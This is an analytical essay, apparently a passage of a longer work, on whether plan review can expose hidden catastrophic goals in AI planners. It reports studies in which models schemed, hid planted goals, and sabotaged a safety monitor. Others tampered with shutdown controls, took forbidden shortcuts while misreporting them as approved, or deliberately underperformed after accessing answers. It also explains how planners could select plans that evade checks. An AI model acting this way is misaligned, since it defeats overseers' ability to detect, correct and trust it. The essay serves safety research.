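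*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the attainable values with scores from any set of evaluators and adjusts the penalty's weight as harms occur. However, the method needs a safe baseline, and it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes because it controls the long-run rate of harm.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) takes a related approach that needs no list of test goals. It measures empowerment, which is how much knowing an agent's actions helps predict the states that follow. An agent that can only move between two squares of a grid has little empowerment, because the same few states follow whatever it does. It has more if it can walk around the grid, and more still if it can also move the boxes in its way.

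One method estimates empowerment from written records of language models at work. In small games where researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with them. Empowerment also correlated strongly with average performance across tasks, including web browsing and the use of software tools. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli had earlier criticised empowerment for depending too much on how researchers describe the agent's available actions.

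Song and colleagues propose the measure for evaluating capable agents and suggest that it could help people monitor them, because actions with high empowerment often mark turning points in a task. But the measure can't distinguish an agent that is good at its job from one that is gathering influence for another purpose. It also requires records of what agents have done, while people reviewing a plan have only a description of what would happen. They could simulate the plan to produce such records, but if the simulation left out the misuse of a dangerous design, the measurement would miss it too.

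## What experiments with current AI systems show

Researchers can train a goal into a language model, or state one in its instructions, and watch what it does. Because they know the goal, they can see whether the goal led the model to gather convergent means, and whether people who didn't know the goal found it from that behavior. None of the models in these experiments could have caused a catastrophe, so the experiments can't test Need, but they bear more directly on Motive and Visibility.

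### An audit of a planted goal

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to aim for high scores from reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers in place of human judges during training. They first gave it invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in these programs, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate in them or for answers that end by recommending a film. They then trained it to exploit the flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

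Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, lists the teams' methods as behavioural tests, analysis of the training data and interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. According to the report, the three successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) emphasises another method, inspecting internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can link to particular concepts.

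Neither account mentions power-seeking, and the goal gave the model no reason to seek power, because a model whose goal is a high score for a recipe can achieve it by adding chocolate.

The model hid its goal, as Marks and colleagues had trained it to do, although this looks like an attempt to avoid correction. One of the reward model's 52 flaws was that it gave an extremely low score to any answer admitting that faulty training might affect a model's behaviour, so hiding the goal was another way to score well.

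The experiment refutes the hope that any hidden goal will be revealed by a search for power. It doesn't refute the strict argument, which covers only catastrophic goals, because adding unwanted chocolate isn't catastrophic. It also suggests that reviewing plans is a weak way to find hidden goals, because the successful teams used evidence that a plan doesn't contain.

### Later audits

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar goal into Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Marks and colleagues had sometimes got their model to mention the flaws by having it write the user's next message (1.2% of attempts) or continue a third-person text about the assistant (11.4%). Neither method worked on the Llama model after secrecy training.

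The replication found one internal feature that became active when the model exploited many of the flaws, for example by adding needless decimal places or urging people to vote. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an investigator might not have understood what it meant. The replicators had not run an audit and were unsure whether the feature would have helped in one.

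Automated investigators have had mixed success. The one in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* solved the original audit 13% of the time, or 42% when its developers pooled the findings of many runs.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated investigator on 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model. Using ordinary conversation alone, it made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many different texts for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58%.

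That average combines very different results for different training methods. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger of two kinds of secrecy training. *The Model Organism Lottery* likewise concludes that the training method strongly affects how easily interpretability tools can find a planted behaviour. So these success rates are a poor guide to how often investigators would find a goal that a model had picked up by accident.

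Asking a model about its goals isn't reliable either. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions to the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, which had no planted goal. It falsely confessed on four of them, including by saying that it had a hidden objective.

### A model that wanted to do harm

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) planted a more harmful goal than pleasing reward models. They trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two versions without this training. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to pick out the saboteurs.

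The auditor classified all five models correctly. The automated agent's overall reports and scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two was hard to spot among thousands of conversations. The auditor found that evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations.

The saboteurs revealed themselves by doing damage and by saying that they meant to. One model, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, removed the monitor's ability to detect deception. A check for traces of instrumental goals might have caught that, since a broken monitor makes AI systems harder to correct. But the saboteurs also deleted data and gave unhelpful answers, which harmed Anthropic without gaining them any power. To catch those acts, reviewers would have had to look for harm to Anthropic as well as gains in power.

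In another conversation, an employee told a saboteur to release an AI model without authorisation. The saboteur considered that refusing might build trust and bring it more autonomy for later sabotage, and it refused. Trust and autonomy are convergent means, so this is some evidence for Motive. But an honest model would have refused too, so the auditor could tell the two apart only by reading the saboteur's reasoning. Clark describes this problem for Visibility in *The Veto Variable*.

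Treutlein and colleagues did not train these models to avoid detection, and they expect that sabotage would be much harder to find if it looked like honest mistakes.

### Whether reinforcement learning makes convergent behaviour more common

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for achieving something, so models trained this way are a natural place to look for convergent behaviour. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues asked whether such models are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios on topics including avoiding shutdown, hacking and self-copying. Another model judges whether each answer contains convergent behaviour.

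In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming.

| Point in training | Answers with convergent behaviour |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
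| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in reinforcement learning but ended well below where it had started. A larger model from the same family also ended lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5%. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding correct answers to maths problems gives a model little reason to acquire resources or protect itself. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that training on short tasks need not produce long-term goals. However, a model might also have learned to stop writing about such behaviour.

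The figures are rough because the main judge and a second judge agreed on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak.

The scenarios can also suggest the behaviour they test for. In one, a model is organising a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend, and the prompt asks how it would handle them, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how much wording matters by adding a short passage to the end of each prompt. A Qwen3 model's answers contained convergent behaviour 81.7% of the time when the passage encouraged it to protect its ability to finish its task, and 2.8% of the time when the passage told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. Wording can't explain the changes in OLMo, because Alparslan and colleagues used the same prompts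 throughout, but it makes the absolute rates hard to interpret.

### Shortcuts at work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested what models do rather than what they write. They gave ten models seven computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, and in most versions of the tasks the shortcut was against the rules. In one task, a team was about to run out of cloud computing credit. The model could cut back services and request an extension, or take another team's credit without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut was to tamper with shutdown controls.

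The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

Models took the shortcut more often when it was useful. They took it when it was forbidden in four of 210 runs if the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 if that procedure was blocked. When the shortcut was permitted, they took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task. Telling them that the task was critical had no effect. This is better evidence for Motive than the written scenarios provide, because the models responded to how much the shortcut would help them. But their goals were the assigned tasks, so the experiment doesn't show that models with very different final goals would converge on the same means.

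Reviewing plans could miss these shortcuts. A closer reading confirmed 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those the model had tried the official procedure first. A plan written beforehand might have contained only the official steps. Reviewers would also have to monitor the work, and they couldn't rely on the model's own reports, since one Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved".

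### Long-term goals and what the reasoning revealed

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (September 2026) counted a much larger share of runs as scheming in their benchmark, *SchemeArena*. They gave five models harmless tasks in 400 simulated workplaces, and in some versions they also gave the model a long-term goal. A run counted as scheming if the model covertly pursued a goal that conflicted with its task, either in its reasoning or in its actions.

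The models reportedly schemed in 22% to 32% of runs without a long-term goal and in 74% to 81% of runs with one. When there was no long-term goal, pressure such as a threat to replace the model if it failed raised the rate by only two to eight percentage points.

This is weaker support for instrumental convergence than it appears, because the long-term goals were things like self-preservation, self-improvement and influence, which are already convergent means. A model that protects itself after being told to is following an instruction, so we learn little about whether it would protect itself in order to save whales or make paperclips. A better test would assign goals like saving whales or making paperclips and see whether the model protected itself.

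The lower rates, from runs with no assigned goal, are more relevant to that question. But Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model schemed during screening, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work.

The judge, another language model, is also a problem. On a sample that people had labelled, its accuracy and precision were both 83%, and it missed no scheming. Those figures can all be true only if it labelled every run in the sample as scheming, including the 17% that people had labelled as not scheming. It didn't do this in the main experiment, but the validation gives no evidence that it can recognise a run without scheming.

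The models' written reasoning gave useful but incomplete warning of scheming. Models often noted that the long-term goal conflicted with the task and then justified pursuing it, for example by appealing to future benefits to users. Under pressure alone, they often reasoned about scheming without acting on it. In other runs, they schemed with no sign of it in their reasoning. Reviewers who could read a planner's reasoning as well as its plan would catch more scheming than those who saw only the plan, but they would still miss some.

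Oversight didn't reliably reduce scheming either. Ruan and colleagues also tested instructions that hinted at how to pursue the goal. When these instructions said that people were monitoring the model's actions but not its reasoning, scheming rose by about five percentage points in three of the five models. Clark's calculation implies that good oversight should discourage attempts to gain power, but these models had little to lose because nothing happened to them if they were caught.

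### A goal that ordinary work can serve

Reinforcement learning may also give a model the goal of getting high scores from whatever grades its work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model with this goal does the same work as one whose goal is to help them, as with the two data-centre planners. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this goal in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

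The researchers separated the goal of pleasing the grader from the goal of pleasing users by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If each copy tends to write in the style it thinks the grader rewards, the model favours the grader's preference over the users'. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test.

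Later versions sided with the grader more, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The researchers then did the same with honesty. Each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
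|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tests the method on three models that the researchers had trained, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right goal each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards pleasing the grader, perhaps because the original model already did so before this training.

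Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode, a short-term goal like the grain planner's. It can fully achieve this goal by doing approved work. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* says that today's models probably want the grader's approval for its own sake. If so, they have little reason to gather power to get that approval.

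A model could instead seek approval to avoid being modified, or to gain influence later. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish this long-term motive from the short-term one. It does detect a preference for the grader without any sign of power-seeking, but people can use it only if they suspect that particular goal and can retrain the model.

### Reading goals from behaviour and internal activity

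A model may gather useful items even when it doesn't need them. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model walk through small mazes to a goal square. The model always fetched the key when a locked door blocked the way. When they removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key in 67% of runs.

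An observer who saw the key and inferred that the model was trying to open a door would have been wrong. The model may have learned to associate keys with progress. Similarly, a planner might request extra computing power out of habit, and reviewers would find a trace with no hidden goal behind it.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model represented itself and the goal square, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This helps researchers distinguish a model that has a different goal from one that represents its own position incorrectly, which they may not be able to do from behaviour alone.

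Developers have begun to use similar methods on much larger models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Such monitors can reveal something that a plan leaves out. But the maze researchers knew to look for a square on a grid, and Anthropic knew to look for awareness of a grader. A hidden goal might be one that nobody has thought to build a probe for.

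## How much reassurance a plan without traces gives

The counterexamples to the five premises show that a catastrophic hidden goal is not guaranteed to leave traces in an AI's plans. Looking for traces can still be useful, just as a blood test can be useful even if it sometimes misses a disease. Reviewers can ask how probable such a goal still is after they have looked for traces and found none.

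### Forward and inverse questions

Instrumental convergence is about predicting what an agent will do from its goal, whereas reviewers have a plan and must infer the goal behind it. An action can be common among agents with a certain goal even though few of the agents that take it have that goal. For example, most bank robbers visit the bank beforehand, but hardly anyone who visits a bank is planning to rob it.

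To answer the inverse question, reviewers need to know how common catastrophic hidden goals were before the check, how often plans that serve them pass, and how often harmless plans pass. Bayes' rule combines the three:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (share of catastrophic plans that pass ÷ share of harmless plans that pass)

Here a catastrophic plan is one that serves a catastrophic hidden goal. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The convergence thesis can help estimate only what share of catastrophic plans would pass a check for traces, not how many planners have such goals.

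A plan without traces is also weaker evidence of safety than a plan with traces is of danger if planners know that people judge them by their plans. A dangerous planner then has a reason to submit a plan without traces, while a harmless planner has little reason to add them.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 plans, of which 100 are catastrophic. The check flags 90 of those 100, and it also flags 180 of the 900 harmless plans. That leaves 730 plans that pass, and ten of them are catastrophic, so a clean result lowers the risk from 10% to about 1.4%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real plans. The table shows what happens if the check misses more of the catastrophic plans:

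| Catastrophic plans missed | Catastrophic plans that pass | Harmless plans that pass | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
| 70% | 70 | 720 | 8.9% |
| 80% | 80 | 720 | 10.0% |
| 100% | 100 | 720 | 12.2% |

In the last row, the risk is higher than before the check because the reviewers removed 180 harmless plans and no catastrophic ones. Harmless plans pass 80% of the time in this example, so the check is worthless if catastrophic plans also pass 80% of the time.

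A high pass rate is therefore not reassuring in itself. *Calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate on a safety test of AI models means much less if the test detects 60% of problems than if it detects 99%.

The remaining risk also depends on the starting figure of 10%, and people disagree widely about that figure. With the better check, a clean result leaves a risk of about 0.1% if 1% of plans are catastrophic, and 11% if half of them are. Even a 1.4% risk is high when the harm is permanent. If reviewers approve 50 plans that each carry that risk, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is catastrophic is about even.

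### Why miss rates don't carry over

Researchers could try to measure the miss rate by planting catastrophic goals in AI systems and counting how many of their plans the check misses. But a miss rate measured on one set of cases may be wrong for another. Doctors call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test is most often wrong about people who are close to the cut-off for having a disease, so it performs better in a study that compares very ill people with healthy ones.

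In their hypothetical example, a doctor reads two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. In the first, which compares infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test detects 97% of infections and clears 97% of uninfected people. In the second, which covers the general population, it detects 72% of infections and clears 92% of uninfected people. If 10% of the doctor's patients have an infection, a patient who tests negative has a 0.3% chance of being infected according to the first report's figures and a 3.3% chance according to the second's.

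The saboteurs that Treutlein and colleagues planted often said that they meant to do harm, so a check that catches them may do much worse on a planner that doesn't state its purpose.

Plan review has a further problem that medicine mostly lacks, which is that the planner can choose which plan gets tested. Suppose a planner has thought of ten plans that would serve its goal, and the check has a 10% chance of missing each one. The chance that it would miss at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the planner can predict which plan will pass, it submits that one, so the miss rate rises from 10% to 65%, and a clean result leaves a risk of 8.3%. With 50 plans to choose from, the miss rate is over 99% and the risk is 12.1%, even though the check would still miss a plan picked at random only 10% of the time.

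This calculation assumes the check's mistakes are independent. If every route to the planner's goal required control of the power grid, all 50 plans would contain that step, and a reviewer who could recognise it in one could recognise it in all. How much the planner gains by searching therefore depends on how close Need is to being true for its goal.

Honest planners may also learn what the check flags and leave out harmless steps that look bad. If every plan then passes, honest or not, a clean result leaves the risk at 10%.

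Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that training can select for lies that a weak detector misses, but that a stronger detector can keep lying rare. They trained language models on feedback that scored undetected lies highest, truthful answers lower, and detected lies lowest. With a weak detector, a model that learned by trying out its own answers came to lie in nearly all of them, and the detector missed almost every lie. With a detector that caught nearly all lies before training, fewer than one answer in ten was a lie. A training method that gave the models less opportunity to explore also produced much less lying.

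### Testing at the end

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, the researcher Matt MacDermott describes a way to use a test without teaching AI systems to beat it. He imagines developers with a list of training ideas, only one in ten of which produces an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. They also have a test that 90% of aligned systems pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail, but a misaligned system needs only a small change to pass.

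If developers train an AI to pass the test, MacDermott expects the chance that it is aligned to stay at about 10%, because training will turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. If they instead test each AI only after training and discard those that fail, an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Out of 100 systems, nine of the ten aligned ones pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones.

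He compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and the first person who can do it does speak French. Bob advertises the sentence and the prize on a poster, so the first person to see it looks up the translation.

Reviewers would be in Alice's position if planners wrote their plans without considering the check. The reviewers could then reject a plan that failed and ask a different planner for a new one. If they instead asked the same planner to revise its plan until it passed, they would be helping it search for a plan that the check misses.

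*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, disputes the general rule that developers should hold a test back. Training on a test weakens it, but may also produce more aligned systems. In MacDermott's example, if training on the test raised the share of aligned systems from 10% to 60%, the developers would do better than the 50% they get by holding it back, even if every system then passed. The reply also notes that attempts are not independent, because ideas from the same community tend to fail for the same reasons. Each failure should therefore lower people's confidence in the next system that passes. The same reasoning applies to several planners from one developer.

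Reviewers face a similar choice. If they publish a limit on electricity use, honest planners will design factories that use less, but reviewers will then learn less about dishonest planners by checking plans against it. They could publish some criteria and withhold others.

### Gillen's held-out criteria

Jeremy Gillen, an AI alignment researcher, developed a proposal of this kind in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (January 2025). The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Machine-learning developers face a similar problem when a model fits its training data in a way that doesn't generalise, and detect it by testing the model on data they kept out of training. Gillen suggests doing the same with goals. People would describe what they want in several overlapping ways, give the planner some of the descriptions, and use the rest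 to check its plan.

If the goal is to have hot coffee on someone's desk in five minutes, the held-out criteria might be that the building uses a normal amount of energy, nobody hears loud noises and the number of people in the house stays the same. A good plan should meet these criteria without the planner aiming at them. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the goal people wrote down.

The method would work well in the grain example. Reviewers would score the plan on ten years of harvests, as before, and also on the state of the soil in year 20, a criterion they would keep from the planner. The planner's only goal is a high score on Friday, so if it doesn't expect the soil to count, it has no reason to protect the soil or hide the damage, and the plan fails the soil criterion. But someone has to think of checking the soil, and the forecast of its state has to come from someone other than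 the planner.

Gillen's method works less well for the planner that submits the fusion generator because it wants people to die. That planner needs its plan to pass whatever criteria the reviewers have. Even without seeing their list, it can guess that they will ask about weapons, so it can look for a harm they are unlikely to ask about. Gillen says the main flaw in his method is that a planner that knows people will check its plan will treat the check as an obstacle. He also warns that people could keep reworking the goal until a plan passes, and so end up selecting for plans that meet the held-out criteria.

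He tries to solve the first problem by giving the AI the goal of doing the task if people have specified it correctly and shutting down otherwise. The AI would then want an accurate result from the check, just as patients don't tamper with a medical test whose result they need. One commenter replied that patients want the truth because it helps them get well, whereas an AI that prefers a successful plan to shutdown may have a reason to influence the check. Either way, the solution requires developers to choose the AI's goal, and if the planner has a hidden goal, they have failed to do so. Reviewers can use only the simpler part of the proposal, which is to keep criteria from the planner.

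Another objection was that held-out criteria would block clever solutions as well as dangerous ones, because both are unexpected. Gillen answered that they won't if people hold back only things they really want. His list for the coffee includes using the kettle in the kitchen, which would rule out a good coffee from a café, and he conceded that the post may have included too many criteria like this.

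### Held-out tests for coding agents

Tests of coding agents give some evidence on how well held-out criteria work. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of each feature separately. The held-out tests combined those features, as a real user would, without adding requirements. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but many of the programs failed held-out ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

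The gap between the two scores grew with the size of the task. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but giving agents more time to search for a solution did not reliably close them.

A program may fail hidden tests because of an honest mistake, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of cheating. This distinction matters to someone who wants to know the agent's goal, but less to reviewers deciding whether to approve a plan, since they would want to reject a badly flawed plan in either case.

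Held-out tests were less useful in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which chose them at random from the same pool as the visible tests. Three partial solutions by agents passed both sets because the whole pool left out the difficult cases, and a few honest solutions each failed a held-out test. Another language model that read the code was much better at spotting cheating. The contrast with *SpecBench* suggests that held-out criteria should differ in kind from the ones the planner knows. If reviewers publish a limit on electricity, holding back a limit on water may tell them little, because both concern the resources a plan uses. A question about who could misuse the finished product would be more informative.

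### The claim that proponents can defend

A narrower claim survives. A plan without traces is good evidence against a catastrophic hidden goal under four conditions:

- The planner is far-sighted.
- Its goal is open-ended and needs more than the task provides.
- The review covers the whole plan and its aftermath.
- The planner did not select the plan to satisfy the reviewers' criteria.

Turner's theorem and Carlsmith's conditions for power-seeking both support the requirement that the planner be far-sighted. Barak and Edelman would say that training needn't produce many such planners, which limits how often the claim applies but doesn't make it false. A harder objection comes from deceptive alignment, the subject of Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), in which an AI does well in training to gain power later. A patient planner may likewise submit many clean plans so that people trust it with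 a more important one.

An open-ended goal gives the planner a use for more resources than it has, as in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem. Tarsney shows that such an agent will also take risks for power, and that how much risk it accepts depends on how well it expects to do without power. Suppose full power is worth 100 to a planner and a failed attempt is worth 0. If it expects 40 without trying, it will accept up to a 60% chance of failure, but if it expects 95, it will accept at most 5%. Thorstad and Gallow would object that we can't know how a planner weighs the costs without knowing what it wants. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, we have no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it, so agents might still choose power more often than not.

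Reviewers can't tell whether a planner's goal meets these first two conditions. Suppose that half of the 100 catastrophic plans in the earlier example serve far-sighted, open-ended goals, and the check flags 90% of them, so 5 pass. The other half serve short-term or limited goals, or goals the task already satisfies. The check flags these no more often than harmless plans, so 40 pass. A plan that passes the check then has a 5.9% chance of being catastrophic, and most of that risk comes from goals that the convergence thesis doesn't cover.

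The *SpecBench* results support reviewing the whole plan, since programs whose parts each passed their own tests often failed when the parts had to work together. Covering the aftermath is harder. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center, discusses actions that are predicted to lead to good-looking results only because someone has tampered with the sensors. Reviewers who forecast what the sensors will show could approve such a plan. Reviewers might be able to work out who will control a power grid without understanding everything else in the plan, so a commenter on *Detect Goodhart and shut down* goes too far in saying that no problem is left to solve if people can see and understand an AI's plan before the AI carries it out. Still, reviewers have less need to look for traces when they can forecast more of the aftermath.

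MacDermott's argument supports the last condition, but recent models make it difficult to meet. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists reasoning about hidden tests among the ways coding agents try to pass an evaluation without doing the work properly. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model did not need to be shown a list of criteria to allow for a possible check.

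Reviewers can make selection harder by having some criteria written only after the plan arrives, by people who had no part in commissioning it. The same commenter on Gillen's post pointed to the software for NASA's Space Shuttle, which a separate group tested the way a hostile customer would. When that group found an error, engineers corrected it and investigated how it had got there. For plan review, this would mean treating a failed check as a reason to doubt the planner's other plans, including those that have already passed.
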